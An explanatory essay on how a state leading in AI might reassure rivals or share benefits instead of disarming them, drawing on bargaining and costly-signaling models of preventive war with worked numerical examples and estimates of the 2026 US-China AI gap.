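# Offering rivals assurances or shared benefits instead of disarming them

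## The frontrunner's choice between disarming rivals and reassuring them

A state that moves far ahead of all others in artificial intelligence (AI) will have to decide what to do about the states behind it. It could use its lead to take away their means of resisting, by destroying their weapons or the computing facilities their AI depends on. It could also try to make its lead tolerable to them, by promising not to harm them or by sharing the technology and the income from it. Strategists usually discuss this choice with the United States as the frontrunner, meaning the state (together with its companies) that has the most capable AI. China is usually the rival, meaning a state behind the frontrunner that could still resist, race or attack it. The same reasoning would apply if the roles were swapped.

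*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, argues that competition over AI can still be between governments when private companies own most of the technology, because governments can buy what companies build. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also assume that companies have closer ties to their governments than they do. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

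### What a decisive strategic advantage would be

Strategists worry most about a lead large enough to be a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to hold that position indefinitely. The United States' monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 met neither condition, because the country could not use it to dictate to the Soviet Union and could not keep it.

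Nuclear weapons have since made it harder to disarm rivals. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that no nuclear power since the late 1950s could have disarmed its rivals and escaped a devastating reply. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* turns this into a test, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

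The usual account of how AI could bring a state to that point begins with AI research itself. AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, and a small head start compounds into a large one. The leader then converts its better AI into power of other kinds. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists four that enthusiasts expect, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues:

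- military and cyber weapons against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defenses that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to change the international distribution of power
- tools of information control that could manipulate an adversary's political system

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a more specific way to disarm a rival. AI-based intelligence work could reveal where an opponent keeps its warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines, allowing an attacker to strike them with much less fear of retaliation. It is seriously doubtful that any lead in AI would let a state do this to a nuclear power, but a government that fears it may still act on that fear.

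### Why each side might want to strike first

Suppose the frontrunner could disable its rival's arsenal today but expects the rival to catch up within a year. If it waits, the rival may gain the same power over it. A frontrunner that expects only a brief lead therefore has a motive to disarm others while it can, whereas one sure of a permanent lead could wait. Mueller allows that an attack could appeal to a state that had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people across a broad range of important tasks) and was determined to keep its advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress became explosive.

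A war begun on this reasoning is a preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. In a preemptive war, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and tries to strike first. Preventive war is usually unlawful, though preemptive war may be lawful.

The rival can also see that its chances of stopping the frontrunner shrink as the lead grows, so if it means to act at all, it has reason to act early. Patell and Guest call the outcome it fears "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to end another country's existence as a state. A government that expected to be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it. It could start with cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers, which Mueller counts as preventive attacks along with strikes on data centers, chip factories and power plants.

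War could also start without anyone planning it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers afraid for their arsenals would move closer to hair-trigger alert and would have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A frontrunner that expects its rival to strike has another reason to disarm that rival.

Analysts disagree about how likely rivals are to attack the leader. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to follow closely behind the Americans, obtaining their results through espionage and counting on putting the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

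### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller sorts the ways of heading off a preventive attack into three approaches, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

The "protect and preempt" approach makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept incoming weapons, hide its facilities, harden them, or build enough spares that no single loss is crippling. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still look for whatever is left unguarded. A state can also go on the offensive and destroy an adversary's means of attack before the adversary can use or build them. Disarming rivals is the most extreme form of this self-protection, and between the United States and China it could set off a major war.

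The "threaten and respond" strategy deters attacks by making the consequences too severe for the attacker. Nuclear arsenals may already provide much of this deterrence against large strikes. They are poor at deterring malware or the sabotage of a power line, because a massive reply to so small an injury is hard to believe in and the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. Retaliation in kind may also fail, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to ruin the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

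Reassure and reward makes peace more attractive to rivals without changing the consequences of attacking. A government considering war compares it with what it expects from peace, and if it expects ruin, even a very bad war can look acceptable. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel something similar. Heavier threats would do little to deter such a government, since it already expects to lose nearly everything. Promises of safety and a share of the gains at least address its fears.

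Mueller suspects that in the near term reassurance suits other countries better than it suits China. Reputations change slowly, and foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits their existing suspicions. Reassurance also conflicts with the other approaches. A state cannot protect itself as well as possible while staying vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, and technology that calms a rival when the leader shares it also equips that rival to attack. Some measures avoid this conflict. Better tools for tracing cyberattacks to their source, for instance, help the leader and threaten only those planning such attacks.

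### What the leader could offer, and what it would want back

The offers discussed in the following sections fall into four kinds. Shared control, or internationalization, would place the technology under the ownership or management of an international body, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Benefit sharing would leave the leader in control but give others part of the wealth or products that AI yields. Access would let others use the leader's systems, or obtain the chips and know-how behind them. A security guarantee would be a promise not to attack the other state or bring down its government, and perhaps to protect it from third parties. The leader can later stop payments more easily than it can take back capabilities or decision rights that the rival could use to resist it. Offers that grant such capabilities or rights amount to power sharing.

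Any such offer must include an assurance, which is a promise not to harm the other party if it complies or holds back. The assurance has to be a credible commitment, meaning one that others expect the leader to keep. They may expect this because breaking the promise would seriously harm the leader or would be impossible. The strategy's main difficulty is that a leader that keeps growing stronger may later gain by breaking its promise.

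In return, the leader would want the rival to acquiesce, which at a minimum means not attacking. The leader would also like the rival not to race, or at least not to race recklessly. Patell and Guest note that frightened governments might take dangerous shortcuts in developing and deploying AI to keep pace. In a fuller bargain, the rival would accept limits, for example on the size of its AI projects, and let inspectors check that it keeps to them. A rival could agree to only some of this. It could refrain from attacking for years and still build data centers as fast as it could. A rival that disliked the arrangement could still accept it if it preferred it to war.

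A preventive war with a peer or near-peer would probably do extreme harm to the United States even if it had good odds of winning, as Patell and Guest argue, so the frontrunner has reason to offer assurances or shared benefits instead. The damage would begin with the AI industry that gave it the lead and could end with nuclear strikes on its cities. If an offer lowers the chance of war by five percentage points, the leader avoids, in expectation, five percent of the harm the war would do to it. The offer is worthwhile if that gain exceeds what the leader gives up by making it, plus whatever value the leader put on being able to crush the rival. Because the war could turn nuclear, even a small reduction in risk can justify large concessions.

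### Whether reassurance is a concession

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would reassure its rivals for its own benefit, because doing so would make war less likely. It would have to accept only that the ability to overpower them is not worth the risk of fighting a war. This is their answer to those who will object that a state should make no concessions to its adversaries, and that telling them they are safe is already a concession. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States at some points designed its nuclear forces for strategic stability at the expense of its capacity to win a nuclear war.

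The reply is a good defense of promises, since a frontrunner that never meant to overthrow a foreign government gives up very little by pledging not to. It is a less complete defense of transfers. Chips and know-how may strengthen a rival that turns out to be hostile anyway, and the frontrunner has to weigh that against the war it hopes to avoid. The argument also depends on the size of the danger. If Burdette and his co-authors are right that preventive war over AI is improbable, the frontrunner has little risk to reduce, and only assurances that require little sacrifice would be worth offering.

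### The size of the lead in late 2026

The newest measurements put the best public American models roughly three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The low figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on a progress index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model for download on November 4. It grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so any single measurement depends partly on when it is taken.

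The average gap is larger over a longer period. According to the research group Epoch AI, whose data here run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In hacking ability, which bears more directly on security, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the older Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 percent on cyber tests in a joint British and American government assessment in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

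The size of the frontrunner's lead depends heavily on how it is measured. On October 23, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the new model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, only three points below the best American model. The firm then revised the index, adding harder tasks and more tests that it keeps private, and American companies released new models. By early December, the same Kimi model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. 祁 considers the revised index fairer because it gives more weight to long, difficult work than to answering questions.

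Hardware gives some reason to think the lead could last. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. The true gap may also be wider than the public one because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

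Nobody has shown that any state holds a decisive strategic advantage today. A lead of three to seven months would matter enormously if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within that time, which is the case Aschenbrenner had in mind. If progress is slower than that, the rival's tools would be only somewhat older versions of the leader's during those months, and the rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

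## Why a promise made before a shift in power is hard to keep

War destroys wealth and lives, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. An explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from reaching a settlement. Showing that a government expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose is not enough, because some settlement could still have left both sides better off.

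Suppose two states, a leader and a rival, divide an income of 1 in every period. If they fought, the leader would win with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.4. The winner would take all the income from then on, but the war would cost each side 0.1 per period. Fighting is then worth 0.5 per period to the leader and 0.3 to the rival. Any division that gives the rival between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both at least as well off as war would. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined cost of war per period.

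Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might miss such a deal. First, each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and they would have had no reason to believe it anyway. Second, there may be a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but one of them will later have reason to break it. Inspections and franker diplomacy can help with hidden information but do much less for a commitment problem, which can cause a war even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

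Fearon also allowed for disputes over something that cannot be divided, though he doubted they mattered much in practice. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are commitment problems too. Two states that both want an indivisible prize could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't do so because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize.

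### When the rival fights even if it can have everything today

A shift in power creates a commitment problem because the rival's bargaining position depends on what it could get by fighting, which is about to shrink. In this literature, the frontrunner is the "rising" state and the rival is the "declining" one, even if the rival's economy and army are growing.

Let p be the rival's chance of winning a war now, q its lower chance after the shift, and c the cost of war to it per period. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to income one period later compared with income now. At a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 10 in total. For the rival, the value of fighting now is

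(p − c) / (1 − δ)

If the rival waits, the most the leader can give it in the current period is everything, which is 1. After the shift, the leader has to give it only enough to make war unattractive, which is q − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(q − c) / (1 − δ)

The rival does better by fighting whenever the value of war exceeds the value of waiting, which simplifies to

p − δq > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

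This is Fearon's condition with the cost of war spread over time, and it applies as long as a later war would still be worth something to the rival. The left side is larger when the rival's chances of winning fall further. The right side is small when states care a lot about the future, because one period of generosity is worth little compared with all the periods that follow.

### A worked example

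This example uses the numbers above, with a discount factor of 0.9, and assumes that the rival's chance of winning will drop from 0.4 to 0.15 after the first period. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real balance of power. The table shows what each side gets in total.

| Outcome | Rival | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The leader concedes the whole first period, then sets the terms | 1.45 | 8.55 |
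| A binding payment to the rival of 0.3 per period | 3.0 | 7.0 |

If the rival fights now, it expects 0.3 per period, or 3.0 in total. After the shift, war would be worth only 0.05 per period to it (0.15 minus 0.1), so the leader can keep the peace by offering 0.05 per period. Even if the leader gives up everything in the first period, the rival gets 1 in that period and a total of 0.45 from later ones, less than half of what it expects from fighting now.

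A binding promise of 0.3 per period would solve the problem. It matches what the rival could get by war and leaves the leader with 7.0 instead of 5.0. The leader could promise up to 0.5 per period and do no worse than by fighting. But once the shift has happened, the rival will accept 0.05, so the leader can gain 0.25 in every later period by cutting the promised amount to that level. The rival can work this out in advance, so it does not believe the promise and attacks while its chances are still good. The leader ends up with 5.0, a loss of 2.0, because it cannot bind itself.

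Giving the rival more at the start does not remove the difficulty. Even if the rival received all of the first period's benefits, it would still need about 0.22 in each later period to reach 3.0. That is more than four times what the leader would then have to give.

### What changes if the leader does not set the later terms

The figure of 1.45 depends on Fearon's assumption that the stronger side dictates terms after the shift. Powell's test is harder to meet because it holds whoever makes the offers. He considers the most the leader could ever credibly concede. After the shift, the leader could get 0.75 per period by fighting (0.85 minus 0.1), so no one can expect it to settle for less. That leaves at most 0.25 per period for the rival. Waiting could then be worth as much as 3.25 to the rival, slightly more than the 3.0 it expects from war.

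In this example, war follows if the leader dictates the later terms, but some other ways of bargaining would avoid it. To avoid war, the rival would have to secure about 0.22 of the 0.25 that the leader could spare, which is a lot to expect of the weaker party. If the rival's later chance of winning fell below about 0.12, rather than to 0.15, even the largest concession that the leader could credibly promise would be too small to prevent war.

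Powell states the general condition as a comparison between the size of the shift and the savings from peace. War follows if

δL₂ − L₁ > V − (L₁ + R₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are what the leader could get by fighting now and next period, R₁ is what the rival could get by fighting now, and V is the value of everything there is to divide. The left side measures how much the leader's fighting power grows, and the right side is what a war now would waste. In the example the left side is 1.75 and the right side 2.0, so the condition narrowly fails. With a later chance of 0.1 for the rival, the left side rises to 2.2 and the condition holds.

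The same comparison applies to first-strike advantages. If whoever attacks first is much more likely to win, a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and Powell shows that this has the same effect as a sudden loss of power. A rival that fears losing its nuclear forces to a first strike could therefore face a large shift in power even if neither side's arsenal changes.

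### Why repeated dealings stop working

The usual safeguard against broken promises is the threat of losing future cooperation. In a long relationship, this threat can keep both sides honest even without a court to enforce their agreements. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer loses that customer's business, and a state that breaks a trade agreement can expect retaliation.

The remedy works only if the injured party can still do enough harm. In the example, the worst the rival can do after the shift is go to war. War would leave the leader with an average of 0.75 per period, while keeping its promise to give the rival 0.3 would leave it with 0.70, so the leader would break the promise even if it were certain to be punished. A more patient leader would also break it, because it would gain from doing so in every period.

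A promise of less than 0.25 per period is different, because the leader would lose by provoking a war over it. But this restrains the leader only if the rival's threat to fight is believable. If the leader offers 0.06 and war is worth 0.05 to the rival, the rival will take the 0.06. Fearon describes this as a parallel commitment problem on the declining side. If the rival could commit to fighting later instead of giving in, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to attack now.

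Repeated dealings cannot enforce a promise if the weaker side may not survive to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead. Patell and Guest apply this to AI. States hold one another to account through future dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer depend on the system in which those dealings take place. They think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since breaking it would mean ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered as an admired power, but they doubt that this alone would make the promise credible.

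Some analysts are more hopeful about repeated play during the race itself. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to speed up and give less attention to risk. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the costs of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first. Their basic model also gives the country that comes second a positive payoff from using the technology. That is reasonable for many technology races, but it leaves out the loser's main fear in an AGI race, which is what the winner might do to it afterwards.

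### Why the leader's sincerity today does not settle the matter

In the example, the leader's government may fully intend to pay 0.3 per period, and the rival may know this. Fearon assumes that motives never change and that neither side is hiding anything, yet the deal still fails because the leader will be able to keep an extra 0.25 per period at no risk when payment falls due. It will pay only if it values keeping its word at least that much, or if breaking it carries a penalty. A rival also has to consider whether later governments will share the present one's intentions.

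In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, so it need not expect an attack. He gives the example of Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. The United States had no reason to fear an Iraqi invasion, but a state that dominated the region's oil would have had great bargaining power over countries that depended on that oil. Higher oil prices were predictable whatever Saddam Hussein intended. A Chinese government might likewise believe that the United States would never attack it and still worry about the terms that a much stronger United States could dictate on trade or Taiwan.

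German and Austrian leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. Its military power was growing quickly, and a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where its policies threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for peace. Fearon considers such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because Austria would later have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy.

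The problem becomes worse if the bargain weakens the rival. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had wanted to avoid. A frontrunner that asks a rival to limit its AI projects is asking for a similar concession. The rival gives up some future strength first and receives the leader's good behavior later, if at all. But Powell finds that bargaining over small concessions breaks down only when one of them causes a sudden jump in the balance of power.

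### Small, slow and temporary shifts

If the shift in power is small, the leader can keep the peace without making any long-term promise. In the example, the rival accepts a generous offer in the first period as long as its later chance of winning stays above about 0.32, because the offer makes up for what it loses by waiting.

The same is true of a large shift that arrives in small steps. Suppose the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.15 over five periods, by 0.05 each time. The leader can keep the peace by giving the rival 0.75 in the first period, then 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and 0.05 per period from then on. These transfers are worth 3.0 to the rival, the same as war, and the leader keeps 7.0. The rival ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but it has received most of its compensation while it could still fight for it.

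A sudden shift is no safer for being far off. If the rival knows that its chances will collapse in ten periods, a payment of 0.3 keeps it peaceful until the last period before the collapse, when it faces the original choice between 3.0 and 1.45. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

A leader whose advantage is temporary seems to have much less to promise. Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs assurances only until it does. In the example, a rival that would be weak for two periods and then return to its original strength might wait. Even if it got nothing in those two periods, waiting would be worth about 3.19 to it, more than the 3.0 from war. But a brief lead also gives the leader the familiar motive to strike while it can. In the last period of its advantage, the leader could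 get 7.5 by fighting but at most 7.3 by waiting, even if it took everything in that period, because the rival would soon be strong enough to demand its old share. The leader would therefore attack, and a rival that foresaw this would attack first.

The margin is narrow, and it disappears if the rival recovers in two steps instead of one. So a brief lead is reassuring only if it fades gradually enough that the leader is not tempted to use it before it is gone. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

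A state can be tempted to fight even when the balance of power is not shifting, if maintaining that balance is expensive. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower, who seems to have believed that deterrence would work, worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

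The leader could also give up some of the power that makes its promise hard to believe. Fearon mentions this possibility, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models it. In the model, states can trade the sources of military strength as well as territory, and shifts in power then never lead to war. A rising state that hands over or destroys enough of its strength can't demand too much later. In the worked example, the leader would gain by limiting its power so that the rival's chance of winning never fell below 0.32, because the leader could then keep 7.0 instead of fighting for 5.0.

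States have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their fleets, which required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, great powers that gained territory often let others take compensating territory, usually from a weaker state. The partition of Poland in 1772 compensated Austria for Russia's victories over Turkey.

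Chadefaux also explains why such deals can fail:

- A state cannot easily hand over knowledge, experience or training.
- Some sources of power come in large lumps, such as a first nuclear weapon, so the rising state may be able to give only too little or too much.
- Wealth can turn into military strength. A state might have to slow its own economy to reassure its neighbors, and he doubts that China would do so.

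All three obstacles are likely to matter for AI. A leader can count and transfer computing chips, much as it could with ships, but it cannot give up what its researchers have learned. The systems that might threaten a rival are also expected to make the leader rich.

### The objection that power shifts often pass peacefully

States rise and decline all the time, and most of these changes do not end in war. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* starts from this observation. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor was counting wars, not the shifts in power that passed without one.

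The theory is consistent with many of the peaceful cases, because it predicts war only when the shift is large and fast compared with the cost of fighting. If war cost the rival more than 0.3 per period in the worked example, instead of 0.1, the rival would accept a generous offer in the first period even if it got nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons may have raised the cost of great-power war well past that point. States may also prevent dangerous shifts before anyone notices them, for instance by not building a fleet that would alarm their neighbors. Finally, the rising state's goals may be compatible with the other side's, and *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that even a large shift need not lead to preventive war in that case.

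These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. A peaceful shift could mean that the mechanism is weak or that governments saw the danger and avoided it. Testing is also difficult because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, leaders act on the shifts they expect, while researchers can usually measure only the shifts that happened. Fearon does not think the preventive motive was enough to cause the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

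Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that theorists have concentrated on the wrong kind of shift. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, not unplanned economic growth. If others can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But if a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli, and its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

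AI does not fit neatly into either category. Companies build data centers openly and largely for commercial reasons, so a rival cannot treat each new one as a military provocation. But laboratories can keep their best models private, so a rival could see that the leader was growing stronger without knowing how much stronger it already was.

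## Why signals of good intentions may not convince

In the bargaining model, the deal can fail even though the rival knows exactly what the leader wants. A real rival would also have to guess at the leader's intentions. One American government might be content to live alongside a much weaker China, while another might use an overwhelming advantage to bring down the Chinese state. Officials in Beijing could not easily tell which kind they faced, because both would want to appear restrained, the aggressive one until its advantage was secure.

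Private assurances do little to solve this problem because any government can make them without giving anything up. Theorists call such statements cheap talk. Costly signals, by contrast, are meant to reveal a state's intentions by requiring sacrifices that a state with other intentions would not want to make. In the appendices to their study, Patell and Guest use simple games to work out whether costly signals could reassure a rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They find that some kinds of cost cannot reassure such a rival, however large they are.

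### The signaling game

The leader in the game is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating the rival, while an aggressive one gains an amount V_D. The game has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a signal with a cost of m.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
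3. If the rival has waited, the leader obtains its decisive advantage and either exploits it or holds back. Exploitation costs the rival V_B, which is more than c. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal.

Suppose each side loses 10 from a war, an aggressive leader gains 100 from dominating the rival, and the rival loses 100 from being dominated. These numbers are illustrative and unrelated to those in the bargaining example.

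Without a signal, the rival has to choose between attacking, which brings a certain loss of 10, and waiting, which risks a loss of 100. It will wait if it thinks the chance that the leader is aggressive is 10 percent or less. If it thinks the chance is higher, it will attack unless a signal improves its opinion of the leader or gives even an aggressive leader a reason to hold back.

### Four kinds of cost

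Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costs by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards. This gives four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** The sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public promise is the standard example, since a government that breaks one may lose support at home and trust abroad.
- **Sunk costs:** The sender pays now and cannot get the money back. If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, the construction is a sunk cost.
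- **Installment costs:** The sender pays later, whatever it does. Guarding and staffing the base is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a NATO base with 20 warheads.
- **Reducible costs:** The sender pays now but recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they reduce a state's losses if it carries out a threat to fight.

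Most of these examples concern threats, which a state makes believable by showing it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest apply the same four kinds of cost to promises of restraint. A reducible cost is then something like a deposit, which the leader gets back by leaving the rival alone.

The table shows what an aggressive leader ends up with after sending each kind of signal. For a restrained leader, V_D is zero.

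| Kind of cost | The rival attacks | The leader exploits its advantage | The leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

With sunk and installment costs, the leader incurs m whether it exploits its advantage or holds back, so the signal does not affect which it chooses.

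### Why an aggressive leader copies sunk costs

A restrained leader would give up at most 10 for a gesture that prevented the war, because it would lose 10 by fighting. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 110, since it would avoid the same loss and then gain 100 from domination. The gesture's sunk cost must therefore exceed 110 to deter the aggressive leader from making it, but the restrained leader would prefer war to any sunk cost above 10.

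A leader that spent 50 on such a gesture could even make the rival more suspicious, because only an aggressive leader could gain more than 50 from it.

The problem remains even if war would be more destructive. If war did 1,000 units of harm to the leader, a restrained leader would give up as much as 1,000 for peace, and an aggressive one as much as 1,100, because it also values domination at 100. Sunk costs could distinguish the two only if war harmed the restrained leader more than the aggressive one, by a margin greater than the whole value of domination.

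Installment costs fail for the same reason. Quek notes that a state may also stop paying them, and Patell and Guest add that a country whose economy AI had transformed could find sums that look large today trivial.

In an ordinary crisis, the usual worry is that a weakly motivated state will pretend to be determined. A sunk cost can be informative there because a state that is ready to fight may accept a cost that a bluffing state would not. When a state might gain a decisive advantage, the worry is that a determined state will pretend to be harmless. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* found a similar incentive in a model of diplomacy, in which states willing to fight imitated those that were not, to catch the other side unprepared.

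### Penalties that restrain both types

A penalty for exploitation avoids this problem because it falls only on a leader that breaks its promise. If the penalty is 100, an aggressive leader that gains 100 from domination would lose it all to the penalty, so it has no reason to dominate. A restrained leader never incurs the penalty. Both types are willing to accept these terms, so the rival can't tell from their acceptance which type it faces. But it no longer needs to know, since neither would attack it.

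But the penalty has to be large enough. If it were 90, an aggressive leader would still be 10 better off breaking its promise and exploiting its advantage, so the rival would be no safer than before.

A deposit of 100 works in the same way. Its main advantage over a public promise is that the leader has already handed over the money, so the penalty does not depend on voters or foreign governments wanting to punish the leader. But the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so its total loss from the war is then 110 instead of 10.

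Quek's experiments offer some indirect evidence that people find reducible costs convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reducible costs made the threat more believable at both 2 and 10, while sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only at 10. The participants judged threats by invented countries, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese officials would interpret an American promise of restraint.

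An actual leader would have difficulty finding a big enough penalty. The penalty would have to match the value of domination and still hurt once the leader had become far richer and stronger. A leader that feared being overtaken would need an even larger one. If it expected to lose 5 by leaving its advantage unused, the penalty would have to be at least 105 to make it hold back.

### When the two types would behave differently

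None of the four signals reveals the leader's type in the basic game, because an aggressive leader can always accept the penalty and then hold back. This gives it a payoff of zero, which is better than refusing the penalty and losing 10 in a war.

Patell and Guest find that the types can separate if an aggressive leader also dislikes leaving its advantage unused. It might expect the rival to catch up and become a threat. If r is the loss it expects from holding back, separation requires

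m ≥ V_D + c and r ≥ c

In the example, the penalty must be at least 110 and the fear of being overtaken must be worth at least 10. Suppose the penalty is 120 and the fear is worth 20. An aggressive leader that accepts the penalty loses 20 whether it exploits its advantage or holds back. It loses only 10 if it refuses and the rival attacks, so it refuses. A restrained leader accepts, so the rival can tell the two leaders apart. This works with tied hands and with reducible costs, but no sunk or installment cost does the same.

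These conditions are narrow because the aggressive leader must prefer an immediate war to a future in which it might lose its lead. Separation also does not prevent war with such a leader, because when the leader refuses the penalty, the rival concludes that it is aggressive and attacks. A penalty that both types accept and obey is better for peace, even though it does not reveal which type the leader is.

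### Why audiences may not punish a dominant state

The most familiar penalty of this kind is an audience cost, the damage a government suffers when voters or other governments see it break its word. An American president could publicly promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. A rival might believe the promise if it thought the United States valued its reputation highly enough.

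Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A president who backs down from a threat may look weak, but one who breaks a promise in order to defeat a rival may look successful. Spending money on the promise might help a little, since voters may dislike wasted resources more than a broken promise alone.

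Foreign governments may be unable to punish a dominant state, for the same reason that repeated dealings stop working, so the main penalty left is damage to its reputation. In the example, an aggressive leader would have to count that damage as a loss of at least 100, which may well be more than reputation is worth to such a leader.

The evidence on audience costs is mixed even for ordinary states. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. But no experiment on existing states can show how much a state would care about its reputation once it had nothing to fear from others.

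### When leaders change

A rival could judge the present government's intentions correctly and still be wrong about the next government's. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Elections and appointments bring in people with different aims, and individuals can change their minds. The prospect of dominance may also make officials more aggressive. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would give, so a rival may assume the worst about how anyone would use it.

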